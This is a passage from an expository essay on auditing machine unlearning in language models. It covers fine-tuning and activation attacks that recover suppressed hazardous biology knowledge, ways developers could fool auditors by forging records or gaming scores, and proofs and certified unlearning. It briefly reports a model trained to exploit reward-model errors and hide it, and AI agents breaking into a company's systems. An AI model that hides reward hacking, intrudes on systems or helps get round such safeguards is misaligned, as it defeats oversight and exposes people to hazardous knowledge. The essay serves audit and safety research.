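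Those changes require no knowledge of how TAR or RepNoise works. They involve choices that anyone fine-tuning a model has to make, and the ones made in the original evaluations happened to favour the defence.

Tamirisa and colleagues found the cause of one of these findings. Their attacks used the fine-tuning text in a random order, and they had meant to test with new orders. A software library had replaced their seeds with its own default, so the tests used only orders from training. With this corrected, resistance held steady for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000.

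A written description of the method couldn't have included this, because the developers didn't know about it. An outsider could notice the symptom with a blind test, by repeating the attack with new seeds, but would need the code to find the reason. An auditor who saw the symptom without the code would know that the result was fragile, but couldn't easily tell whether the model was weak in general or the first test had been faulty.

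Someone also has to choose the length of the attack. *A Few Steps Further* extends the work to six defences, keeps each one fixed, and continues the same attack for three full passes through the data. The defences eroded. The paper argues that a developer has to settle on a defence before releasing a model, while an attacker decides afterwards how long to train. A report that a model survived 500 steps doesn't show that it would survive more, although it helps an auditor a little to know that nobody tested further.

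### Sweeping the settings

If a single choice of settings is unreliable, the auditor can try many. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for this and applies it to 21 open-weight models with nine attacks. For each pair of model and attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging one that left the model reasonably capable, meaning that it lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

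One study measured whether models still refuse harmful requests, using a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (full and convincing help). Every model, including those with special defences, reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model defended with it scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

Hossain and colleagues list as a limitation that refusal is a different safeguard from unlearning. Their results are more useful for deciding how to test than for judging whether unlearning works.

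In one experiment, they tuned a defence called Booster to withstand a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and harmful examples making up 2% of the data. On one model, Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack on the defended models, the score was at least 0.82 in every configuration. An auditor whose generic test happened to be the weak attack would have reported an almost perfect defence.

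Hossain and colleagues also limit the search to attacks that leave the model capable, and an auditor should do the same. Without the limit, the search found settings that made Qwen3-8B look very harmful while its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A broken model that agrees to everything may be of no use to an attacker. An auditor testing unlearning is less likely to mistake a broken model for a successful attack, because only right answers count on WMDP-Bio. But the auditor can still use the score on other subjects to tell whether an attack failed because the knowledge was missing or because the attack wrecked the model.

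Attacks that fine-tune a model on harmful examples combined with jailbreak prompts did the most damage on 14 of the 21 models. An auditor who ran only that type of attack would have underestimated the risk from the other seven.

An auditor who doesn't know the unlearning method can make up for much of that by sweeping over many attacks, because a broad enough search will sometimes include the one the developer left out. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers put the limit of the best defences at several hundred. The gap arose because the outside testers tried harder. It is hard to say whether they also knew more about the defences than an ordinary auditor would, since the methods were mostly public.

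### Comparing informed and blind auditors

Researchers could directly measure how much disclosure helps auditors by giving two equally skilled teams the same unlearned model, telling only one how the developer made it, and comparing what the teams recover. No such experiment seems to have been published for unlearning.

The closest example is a game that the AI company Anthropic ran with its own researchers, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to work out what it was. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, who later released a public copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), explain that the model exploited systematic errors in its reward model, the program that scored answers during training, and hid that it did so. Goyal, Cen and Ho report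 in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not.

This supports the idea that auditors do better with more information, but it is weak evidence about disclosing an unlearning method. Training had added something that the model hid, whereas unlearning is supposed to remove something. The successful team had the weights as well as the data, and the weights alone might have been enough. Neither team was told how the training worked, so the result doesn't compare auditors who knew the method with auditors who didn't. Only one team was limited to queries, so its failure could have come from bad luck or less experience.

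The training data is the part that applies best to unlearning. A team reading it can see what the model was being trained to do, much as an auditor with a forget set can see what the developer was trying to remove. If the data made the difference, that would suggest that disclosing the forget set helps auditors. The forget set is also the part of the method that developers have the best reason to withhold.

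To do the comparison properly, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could send, and how large it was. They drew curves connecting the combinations that gave equally good audits. The curves show how much extra data or computing power would make up for less access.

Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, but access was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. This dependence on the task is another reason to be careful about applying the result of the hidden-objective game to unlearning.

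They didn't vary what auditors knew about how the developer built the model, though they mention that documentation could be added. Testing this for unlearning would be fairly simple. Researchers could make a set of unlearned models, some of them hardened against fine-tuning, give auditors a fixed number of fine-tuning runs, and tell half of them the method. Comparing the two groups would give developers and auditors an estimate to bargain over, such as "knowing the method is worth about 50 runs".

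### Where disclosure adds most

Until somebody runs that experiment, existing results give some idea of when the method is worth asking for. If a developer has used something like RMU, has not tried to harden the model, and has given auditors the weights, disclosing the method adds little, because a few steps of fine-tuning will usually show whether the knowledge is gone.

It adds much more when the auditor can't fine-tune. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best prompt attack raised the RMU model to only 0.34 and the representation rerouting model to only 0.28, so an auditor with a chat window would probably have passed both. If the developer says that it used RMU and gives the settings, the auditor can apply the same procedure to a public model and fine-tune that. This is only indirect evidence about the model under audit, but it is better than a handful of failed prompts. (A developer could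 also fine-tune the model on the auditor's behalf and return only the scores. This would keep the weights private without requiring any disclosure, if the auditor trusts the developer to run the job honestly.)

After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't query the main model involved. Auditors with so little access depend heavily on what the developer tells them.

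A small testing budget matters less for ordinary unlearning, where 16 steps of fine-tuning take very little compute, than for a hardened model. Tamirisa and colleagues' 26 attacks, at around 500 steps each and repeated with three seeds, come to about 39,000 steps, more than two thousand times as many. Nine attacks with 40 settings each, as in the TamperBench tests, would mean 360 trials on one model. An auditor who can run only 20 trials has to choose among them, and a list of the attacks the developer already trained against is a good guide to which ones would be wasted.

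Knowing the method matters most when the developer has trained the model to resist the auditor's tests, because generic tests can then be falsely reassuring. In that case, the auditor needs details of the attacks the developer simulated, including which weights they changed. It is also useful if the developer can truthfully say that it simulated no attacks and didn't use fine-tuning tests to choose its settings. If a model wasn't prepared for fine-tuning and still doesn't recover the knowledge, it is much more likely to have lost it.

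## What an audit shows when the method stays secret

When a developer keeps its unlearning method secret, an auditor may run every test they can think of and recover none of the knowledge the developer tried to remove. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the tests were to catch a failed removal. Secrecy makes the tests less likely to catch one, and makes that likelihood harder to estimate.

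### Two claims about a secret method

Engineers call protection that depends on hiding how something works "security through obscurity". MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes reliance on it as *CWE-656*. GCVE's copy of the entry, *Reliance on Security Through Obscurity*, says a product has this weakness if "knowledge of its algorithms or key data is sufficient to defeat the mechanism".

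If a developer keeps its unlearning method secret, attackers may well struggle to recover the knowledge because they don't know the method. But the secrecy also weakens the developer's claim that the knowledge is gone because an auditor found none, since the auditor may have struggled for the same reason.

A developer will find it hard to argue strongly that keeping the unlearning method secret protects the model and also that passing an audit without it shows the unlearning worked. If secrecy seriously hinders skilled attackers, it presumably hindered the auditor too, so the auditor's failure to recover the unlearned knowledge is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. If secrecy barely slowed the auditor, the pass is stronger evidence, but then secrecy isn't protecting the model much and the developer would lose little by sharing the method. The conflict is smaller if the auditor has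 the weights and attackers have only a chat window, because the auditor may then be better placed than the attackers even without the method.

*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) gives child-proof locks as an everyday example of obscurity. They usually have no key, and only the obscurity of the mechanism keeps a toddler out. Parents are right to use them, but a toddler's failure to open a cupboard doesn't show that it contains no bleach.

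### How much a pass should change an auditor's mind

Some invented numbers can show how much a pass should change an auditor's view. Suppose the auditor thinks, before testing, that there is a 70% chance that the developer has only suppressed the knowledge. Suppose also that a model that has really lost the knowledge always passes.

In a hypothetical set of 100 models put through unlearning, 70 still hold the knowledge and 30 don't. An auditor who doesn't know the unlearning method and catches suppression 40% of the time will catch 28 of the 70 and pass 42. An auditor who knows the method and catches suppression 90% of the time will catch 63 and pass 7.

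| Auditor | Suppressed models that pass | Clean models that pass | Chance that a passing model is only suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Blind, catches 40% | 42 | 30 | 58% |
| Informed, catches 90% | 7 | 30 | 19% |

In general, if p is the chance of suppression before the test and d is the chance that the test catches it, then after a pass:

chance of suppression = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

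Passing a blind audit lowers the probability that the knowledge is suppressed by only 12 percentage points. The developer could truthfully announce that an independent auditor had found no trace of the knowledge, even though the model would still be more likely than not to contain it.

The assumption about false alarms makes little difference here. If one clean model in ten failed, the figures would be 61% and 21%.

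The starting estimate matters much more. A 70% chance that the knowledge remains is arguably generous to the developer, since Shankar and colleagues found that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieved true forgetting. An auditor who started at 95% would still be at 92% after a blind pass and 66% after an informed one, so even an informed pass couldn't establish that the knowledge was gone.

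Learning the method can also change the auditor's starting figure. If the developer says it filtered the hazardous documents out of the training data, the auditor might start at 20%, and even the weak blind test would then lower the figure to 13%. If the developer says it used RMU, the auditor should probably start well above 70%.

A blind auditor also has no good way to check the 40%. An informed auditor can apply the same method to invented facts in a public model and count how often the tests recover them. A blind auditor has to guess an average over all the methods the developer might have used. If the developer used one that nobody outside the company has thought of, the real rate could be close to zero, and a pass would leave the chance of suppression at about 70%.

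Hiring more blind auditors may not make up for keeping the method secret, because their failures probably wouldn't be independent. If they were independent, and each auditor caught suppression 40% of the time, five passes in a row would lower the chance of suppression to 15%, which is better than one informed pass. But if all five ran the same public attacks on a model the developer had trained to resist them, the fifth pass would add almost nothing to the first.

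### When the blind auditor can fine-tune

A 40% detection rate might be reasonable for an auditor who can only chat with the model. An auditor who has the weights can fine-tune the model, and should do much better even without knowing the unlearning method.

Suppose that developers used ordinary unlearning on 60 of the 70 suppressed models and trained the other 10 to withstand fine-tuning. Fine-tuning catches 95% of the ordinary models, whoever runs it. A blind auditor catches 20% of the hardened models, while an informed auditor, who knows which attacks the developer simulated, catches 60%.

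The blind auditor now catches 57 ordinary models and 2 hardened ones, and passes 11 suppressed models. A model that passes therefore has an 11 in 41 chance (27%) of being suppressed. The informed auditor catches 57 and 6 and passes 7, so the chance is again 19%. The gap between the two auditors has shrunk from 39 percentage points to 8.

This supports the developers who say that auditors with the weights don't need the method, but only if hardened models are rare. If 50 of the 70 were hardened and 20 were ordinary, the blind auditor would catch 29, and the chance of suppression after a pass would be 58%, the same as for the auditor with the chat window. For the informed auditor, it would be 41%.

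A blind auditor doesn't know which of these situations they are in, because the developer doesn't disclose whether it hardened the model. One truthful sentence from the developer would help a lot. If the auditor in the first case learned that the model had not been trained against fine-tuning, the chance of suppression after a pass would be 10% instead of 27%. If the auditor learned that it had, the chance would be 65%.

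### Passing in one language and failing in another

An auditor's detection rate also depends on which questions they ask. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, show how a model can pass a standard test and fail the same test translated into another language.

One study used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, translated into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with the Hindi and Chinese also written in the Latin alphabet. TOFU uses a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts. The model passes if the p-value is above 0.1, meaning that the test found no clear evidence of a difference. The test can still miss a real difference, just as an auditor can miss knowledge that remains in the model.

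Lizzo and Heck removed facts about a tenth of the authors from Llama 3, using a method called UNLEARN that locates the facts in the model's weights and takes them out. When they did this in English, the model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed in Hindi written in Devanagari. When they did it in Hindi, the model passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages.

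Poor translation is unlikely to be the cause, since bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of a sample of the Hindi questions. More likely, the model stores each fact partly in a form that all the languages share and partly in forms specific to each language. When the researchers removed the shared part, the model forgot the facts in every language, whereas removing a part specific to one language mostly affected that language.

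An auditor who knew that the developer's forget set was entirely in English would try other languages early. A blind auditor might try them too, but would have to choose among languages, paraphrases, codes and images without knowing which the developer had overlooked. Lizzo and Heck conclude that tests of this kind can't certify that information has been deleted, although they can provide stronger evidence than a single benchmark.

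The main results come from one unlearning method and from invented facts that the model learned by fine-tuning. Biology knowledge from a model's original training may behave differently across languages.

### How secret a method can stay

The developer's other claim, that attackers don't know the method, is true only while the method stays secret. Pavlovic argues that people can hide a key but not a mechanism, even though both are strings of bits on a computer. Encrypted data only has to be secret, he explains, while a disguised program also has to run like the original. An unlearned model is in a similar position, because it has to keep answering questions and its answers can reveal what the developer did.

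Chen and colleagues showed how much a model's answers reveal by training classifiers to tell RMU and NPO models from the originals. They trained the classifiers on answers to 2,900 questions on hazardous topics from WMDP and 2,900 general questions from MMLU, then tested them on 355 new questions from each set and 355 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

One type of classifier used only the text of the answers, while the other used the model's final activations, which the model turns into probabilities for the next word. The table shows their accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

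| Model | RMU, text, hazardous questions | RMU, text, general questions | RMU, text, conversations | RMU, activations, general questions | NPO, text, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1 | 76.9 | 65.1 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 99.9 | 98.9 |

Someone with chat access could detect NPO from the answers to almost any question. RMU was harder to detect from the answers alone. On the smallest model, the text classifier did little better than guessing unless the questions were about hazardous topics, though it did much better on the largest model. Classifiers that used the model's activations detected RMU almost every time.

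NPO is probably easier to detect than RMU because it did more damage to the model. The NPO version of Yi-34B scored 41.5% on MMLU, compared with 72.4% for the original, and answered one ordinary question about public health with a string of meaningless symbols. RMU leaves most answers readable. With NPO, the classifier may therefore be detecting the damage more than the unlearning.

The classifiers don't identify the method, because Chen and colleagues never trained one to tell RMU from NPO. But their measurements suggest that it would be possible. They calculated the entropy of each model's next-word predictions, which is high when the model is unsure and close to zero when it is certain. On hazardous questions, RMU raised Zephyr-7B's entropy from 1.96 to 3.88, while NPO lowered it to 0.001. Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-34B changed in the same directions. (For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures given for NPO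 are identical to those for the original model, which looks like a mistake.)

An outsider would also have practical difficulties. The classifiers were trained on the original model's answers, which an outsider may not have if the company never released that version. Some classifiers worked on models they hadn't seen, such as one trained on Zephyr-7B's activations that was 99% accurate on Yi-34B. But one trained on Llama-3.1-8B did little better than guessing on the other three models. A company that offers only a chat service also doesn't usually give users the activations.

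### Working back from released weights

If the developer releases the weights, outsiders can find out much more. Chen and colleagues found traces of RMU in the activations of the layers it had edited, such as layer 7 of Zephyr-7B and layers 13 to 15 of Yi-34B. So an outsider could learn which layers RMU edited, one of its most useful settings, by inspecting the model.

If the original weights are public too, an outsider can go further without knowing anything about the method. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this in a few steps:

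1. Subtract the original weights from the unlearned ones.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a table of numbers into its most important directions, to find the main directions of change in each layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model and record how closely its activations usually line up with each direction.
4. Flag any new text whose activations fall outside the usual range.

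The detection method was able to flag many exchanges about unlearned topics in three published models. It flagged 91% of them in a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, 36% in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, and 95% in a model that had unlearned harmful content by representation rerouting. It raised false alarms on less than 2% of ordinary conversations.

They also ran a large mixture of user conversations through the models and examined those that produced the most extreme readings. For the first model, many of these conversations were about Harry Potter, so someone who didn't know what the developer had removed could have found out. This works only if the conversations include the topic. Removing the flagged directions from the activations recovered 77% of Zephyr-7B's original WMDP-Bio performance. This recovery method worked least well on the Harry Potter model.

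Outsiders can use this technique when a developer fine-tunes a public model and publishes the result, because they can compare the two sets of weights. The technique is less reliable if the developer releases only the unlearned weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried analysing a model's weights without the original for comparison, and their analysis worked perfectly on some models and hardly at all on others.

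Some developers may even want unlearning to leave traces. *ForgetMark* (2026) proposes unlearning a small set of prompts and answers so that a model's owner can later recognise a copy by its unusually low probabilities for those answers.

An auditor can also use all of these techniques, but they take time. Working out which layers the developer edited, for example, leaves less of a short engagement for testing those layers.

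### When obscurity helps

There is a respectable case for secrecy in security. Swire contrasts the computer security slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the military slogan "loose lips sink ships" in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), his email announcing the paper *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). One factor in his model is how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, for example.

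Someone who attacks a chat service sees only its answers, and the company has a chance to notice each attempt. With a released model, an attacker can download the weights, make as many attempts as they like unobserved, and see exactly what happened inside the model each time.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack on a chat service works once in 10,000 tries if the attacker doesn't know the unlearning method, and once in 200 tries if they do. The company closes an account after ten suspicious questions. On average, an attacker who doesn't know the method would need 1,000 accounts to succeed, and one who does would need 20. Many people could get 20 accounts, but getting 1,000 without the company noticing would be difficult.

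If the company releases the weights, it has no accounts to close, and the attacker can run one attempt per second on their own machine. The attack takes a little under three hours on average without the method and a little over three minutes with it. Secrecy therefore delays the attack by less than three hours, and the attacker would probably fine-tune the model instead.

The company with the chat service can fairly say that its secrecy makes the knowledge harder to extract. An auditor can check parts of this claim, for instance by asking suspicious questions and seeing whether the company closes the account. But secrecy doesn't show that the knowledge is absent from the model. The estimate of 1,000 accounts assumes that the knowledge is still there, since otherwise no number of accounts would be enough to extract it.

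Similarly, according to GCVE's copy of the catalogue entry, obscurity in general can be "one small part of defense in depth" because it makes more work for an attacker, but relying on it as the main protection is a significant risk. A company could reasonably keep its unlearning method secret in addition to monitoring its users and limiting their accounts.

Pavlovic goes further in defending obscurity, and suggests that defenders do better when they study their attackers. In a game he describes, a defender who only protects his borders slowly loses, because the attacker can see where he is weakest. A defender who gives up a little ground can watch the attacker's moves and may win in the long run. A company running a chat service can do something similar by studying the questions people use to get around its protections and then changing the model. A developer that releases its model's weights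 can't do this, because it can't see what people do with them.

He also describes how security through obscurity fails over time. DVDs are encrypted to prevent copying, but each disc has to carry its own key, or nobody could play it. The protection relied on people not knowing where to look, and eventually people reverse-engineered the system. The encryption was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key in 18 seconds. A released model that only suppresses hazardous knowledge is somewhat like a DVD, since every copy still contains the knowledge the developer is trying to protect.

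Even Pavlovic assumes that attackers will get the system's code, and hopes that defenders can make it hard to work out an attack from it. This is some comfort to developers who worry that describing their method would show attackers how to defeat it, because someone who understands a method still has to find a weakness in it and a way to exploit it.

### Who finds the weakness first

A newer argument against obscurity concerns who chooses to examine a system. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers as players in a game. Each player chooses a system to examine, and the first to find its flaw wins. Good players report flaws so that the owner can fix them, and bad players exploit them. Only closed systems take resources to examine.

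Bad players tend to gain more from a flaw, since they can sell it or use it to steal, while good players mostly earn reputation and small rewards. So bad players are more willing to put in the effort to examine a closed system, and good players tend to choose open ones. Park and Park prove that, with enough players, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaws found first by someone who will exploit them.

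Park and Park apply the argument to security generally, though they mention that AI companies have used similar reasoning to justify keeping models secret. The model gives both types of player the same range of skill, so the result doesn't depend on good players being less skilled. It does require that at least some good players can examine open systems for free. If everyone has to pay even a small cost, the proof doesn't directly apply, although Park and Park believe open systems would still be safer in practice.

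The argument applies only partly to unlearning. When a good player finds a flaw first, much of the benefit is that the owner can then fix it, but a developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. If the weights will be released, good players need to examine the model beforehand, when usually only the developer and its auditors can.

Park and Park compare systems that are open to everyone with systems that are closed to everyone. A developer that describes its method in confidence to an auditor falls between the two, because it makes the model easier to examine for one well-intentioned party but not for anyone else.

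## Checking that a disclosed method is true and sufficient

An auditor who receives a description of an unlearning method, even in confidence, still has to check that the description is true and that the method removes the knowledge. The developer may not have run the procedure it describes, or may have run it on a different model. A developer might also truthfully report using RMU, even though RMU leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights. Another might describe a good method, such as keeping hazardous papers out of the training data, without having used it.

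### Forged training records

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that auditors can't verify claims about training data by inspecting the finished weights. They consider a dishonest model owner who trained on somebody's data, receives a request to delete it, and wants to prove compliance without changing the model. Many definitions count a record as unlearned if training without it could have produced the model's weights. Because different datasets can lead to the same weights, the original weights may already meet this definition.

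Each training step moves the weights according to the average effect of a batch of examples, and many batches have the same average. Suppose a hospital's model has a single weight that estimates its patients' average age. At each step, the weight moves halfway towards the average age of two patients. It starts at 50, and the first batch is Alice, who is 30, and a 50-year-old man. Their average age is 40, so the weight moves to 45.

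When Alice asks the hospital to delete her data, the hospital finds two other patients, aged 38 and 42, whose average age is also 40, and replaces Alice's batch with them in the training record. Repeating the step with the new batch still gives 45, so the record looks correct, but the model hasn't changed and Alice's age helped produce it.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A training record lists the weights w_i before each step and the batch x_i used in it. A checker accepts the record if every step satisfies

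d(w_{i+1}, g(w_i, x_i)) ≤ τ

where g is the training rule, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and τ is a small tolerance. The checker needs the tolerance because different chips round numbers differently, so nobody can repeat a step exactly. To forge the record, the owner replaces some of the batches, keeps all the weights, and stays within the tolerance.

Larger batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical distance between two batches' averages. Thudi and colleagues prove that an owner who can choose the batch size and keep collecting data can find datasets that allow forging to within any tolerance above zero. They also tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For steps that had used the image to be forgotten, they drew random batches without it and kept the one whose result was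 closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the forged weights were about 10⁻⁶ away from the real ones. When they drew the replacements from a pool of only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance was still below 10⁻⁴.

They forged individual steps, not a whole training run, and they acknowledge that a stricter check might catch the forgeries. Their theorem shows only that forgeable datasets exist, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular company could forge its records.

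A hospital that used forging would be lying about whether it had retrained the model, though the forging itself may do little harm. If other patients' data could have produced exactly the same model, the model probably reveals little about Alice, and Thudi and colleagues note that this resembles a privacy guarantee.

### Forging a whole field of knowledge

Forging the absence of one person's record is much easier than forging the absence of virology papers. The method that Thudi and colleagues used takes μ × N × M gradient calculations, where μ is the number of records to forget, N is the number of passes through the data, and M is the number of candidate batches tried at each step. Retraining takes N gradient calculations for each batch in the dataset. So forging takes less computation than honest retraining only if μ × M is smaller than the number of batches. With 200 candidates per step,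 forging saves computation for one record if the dataset has more than 200 batches, but for 10,000 papers only if it has more than two million.

The replacements would also be hard to find. The theorem assumes they come from the same kind of data as the originals, but the owner would need batches of ordinary text that change the weights in the same way as virology papers. This may be impossible, but experiments on handwritten digits can't show that.

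However good a forged record looks, an auditor with the weights can still refute a false absence claim by fine-tuning the model.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer's "only possible auditable claim to unlearning" is that it used a particular algorithm designed to allow outside scrutiny. This is a strong argument for disclosing the method when a developer claims to have unlearned somebody's data, because an auditor can't check that the developer used an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is.

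### Evidence that a developer computes for itself

A developer could instead offer a measurement that shows the effect of the deletion. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose one and call the property it measures auditability. For a question x and an answer y of T words or word pieces, the developer calculates

G(x, y) = (1/T) Σ_t [ log p_original(y_t) − log p_unlearned(y_t) ]

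The measure is the average drop in the log-probability of each token of the answer, given the question and the tokens before it. If the drop is large for the forget set and close to zero for the retain set, the developer can point to a clear difference. The auditability score is the chance that a random example from the forget set has a larger drop than a random one from the retain set. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

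Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods for auditability, forgetting, preserved knowledge, and resistance to outsiders who try to detect what the developer removed. No method did well on all four. They then added two stages. The first trains the unlearned model further until the log-probability of each token in the forget-set answers has dropped by 6 on average, which makes a token about 400 (e⁶) times less probable. On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter model and a tenth of the authors to forget, this raised the auditability of gradient ascent from 0.623 to 1.000.

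A drop that large can make the model's answers look odd, so the second stage hides it. The system drafts each answer with the original model and calculates the drop. If the drop is too large, the system discards the draft and tries up to three more times, blocking the words of rejected drafts. If no draft passes, it uses the one with the smallest drop.

An auditor would want to know that the model that writes the answers still has all the knowledge the developer was asked to remove, and that the unlearned model only helps to filter the drafts. The developer could report nearly perfect auditability for the deployed system, but a claim that the knowledge is absent from it would be false.

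The score has a problem even without the second stage, because a large drop shows that the developer made certain answers less probable, and suppression does that too. RMU scored 0.999 on the same task, and Łucki and colleagues recovered everything that RMU had suppressed in another model. DPO scored 0.997 with a 3-billion-parameter model, yet in one of the sample conversations the DPO model gave the exact name of a fictional author's award.

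The developer calculates the score itself, using whichever of four versions of the statistic best separates the two sets, and may train the model directly on that statistic. An auditor would have to repeat the calculation, which requires the forget set and both versions of the model.

Tiwary and colleagues call their definition a starting point. They tested resistance only against outsiders who see the system's answers, and they warn that anyone with the weights might use the engineered drop to extract the deleted data. They therefore think the method is unsuitable for models with public weights. On a benchmark of news articles, where the forget and retain sets overlap heavily, their system scored 0.380 for preserved knowledge, compared with an average of 0.569 for the methods without it.

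### Proving that a procedure ran

The simplest check is to repeat the unlearning run. A developer that doesn't want to hand over everything this requires has other options, which can also protect its trade secrets.

Before the audit, the developer can commit to its code and settings by giving the auditor a cryptographic hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can realistically find a second file with the same one. If the developer later shows the auditor the files, the auditor can check that they match the hash. The developer has to add a long random number to the files before hashing them. Otherwise, in the invented example with 2,400 combinations of method, layer and strength, an outsider who saw the hash could calculate the hash of every combination and see which one matched. A commitment stops the developer from changing its description afterwards, but the description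 could have been false from the start.

**Trusted hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip then signs a statement of which program it ran, on which inputs, and with what output, using a key the manufacturer built into it. The auditor can check the signature without seeing the developer's settings, but has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection.

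**Zero-knowledge proofs** let the developer prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. The auditor could confirm that the unlearned weights came from running the committed code on the committed forget set, and learn nothing more about either. The guarantee relies on mathematics instead of trust in a hardware manufacturer. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the run itself, so a short unlearning run that edits three layers is a more realistic candidate than the full training of a large model.

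All of these can help show that the developer's account of the run is true, but none shows that the method works. A developer could prove that it ran RMU with strength 6.5 at layer 7, and brief fine-tuning would still restore the biology knowledge the run was meant to remove.

The auditor also needs to check what the proof covers. Thudi and colleagues point out that verified computation doesn't prevent forging, because the owner can correctly compute a step on a batch it chose as a forgery. They think the auditor would also need controls on where the data came from. A proof about the unlearned weights also doesn't help if the company deploys a different model. In Tiwary and colleagues' system, a developer could prove that it had unlearned one model correctly while using another to generate answers.

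### Unlearning with a mathematical guarantee

Certified unlearning is the best attempt to answer the question of whether a method works, because it comes with a proof about the procedure itself. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, give the usual definition. Let A be the training algorithm, U the unlearning algorithm, D the full dataset, D_f the forget set and D_r the retain set. U is (ε, δ)-certified if there is a reference algorithm Ā, such as retraining from scratch, for which every forget set and every set S of possible models satisfy

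Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(D_r) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The probabilities come from random choices made while the algorithms run, usually random noise that they add to the weights.

In words, no outcome can be much more likely after unlearning than after training without the forget set. The number ε limits how much more likely it can be, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose δ is zero and an observer initially thinks the finished model is equally likely to have come from unlearning or from the reference algorithm. The table shows how much seeing the model could change that belief.

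| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities, e^ε | Highest possible confidence that the model came from unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |
| 50 | about 5 × 10²¹ | almost 100% |

An ε of 0.1 is a strong guarantee, while an ε of 10 allows an observer to be practically certain. These values are upper limits, so a method with a large ε may still work well, but its proof is not evidence that it does.

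The hospital's model shows how noise produces the guarantee. Suppose that unlearning Alice's record leaves the weight at 45.2, while retraining without her would have given 45.0. The hospital adds a random number to the weight before releasing the model, and the reference algorithm does the same after retraining. If both random numbers come from a Laplace distribution (a common choice) with a scale of 2, the guarantee holds with ε = 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. A released weight of 46.7 would then be almost equally likely whether the hospital had unlearned Alice's record or retrained without it.

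An unlearning guarantee is about the algorithm, so an auditor can't confirm it by inspecting the weights. Thudi and colleagues point out that even with certified methods, somebody still has to verify that the developer used the certified algorithm. If a hospital forgot to add the required noise and released a model with a weight of 45.2, nobody could detect the omission from that number alone.

### Testing a guarantee by running the procedure many times

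Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed an audit that looks for evidence against a claimed ε. Their auditor can run the training and unlearning algorithms as often as needed, and knows the model's initial weights and the order in which training uses the data, but not the random noise. The algorithms can stay hidden as long as the auditor can run them.

For certified methods, the audit works like this:

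1. Divide 4,500 images into six groups of 750.
2. Choose three groups at random, train a model on them along with the retain set, and then unlearn them. The model never sees the other three.
3. Look at the unlearned model and guess which three groups it was trained on.
4. Repeat many times and count the correct guesses.

There are 20 ways to choose three groups out of six, so an auditor who learns nothing from the model will guess all three correctly 5% of the time. If the method has an ε of 1 and a δ of zero, the auditor can do this at most 28% of the time. (The distributions of two unlearned models can each differ from the reference by a factor of up to e^ε, so they can differ from each other by up to e^{2ε}, and e² / (e² + 19) is 0.28.) If the auditor guesses correctly much more often than that over enough runs, they can conclude that ε is larger than 1. The test gives a lower bound on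 ε, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues report with 95% confidence.

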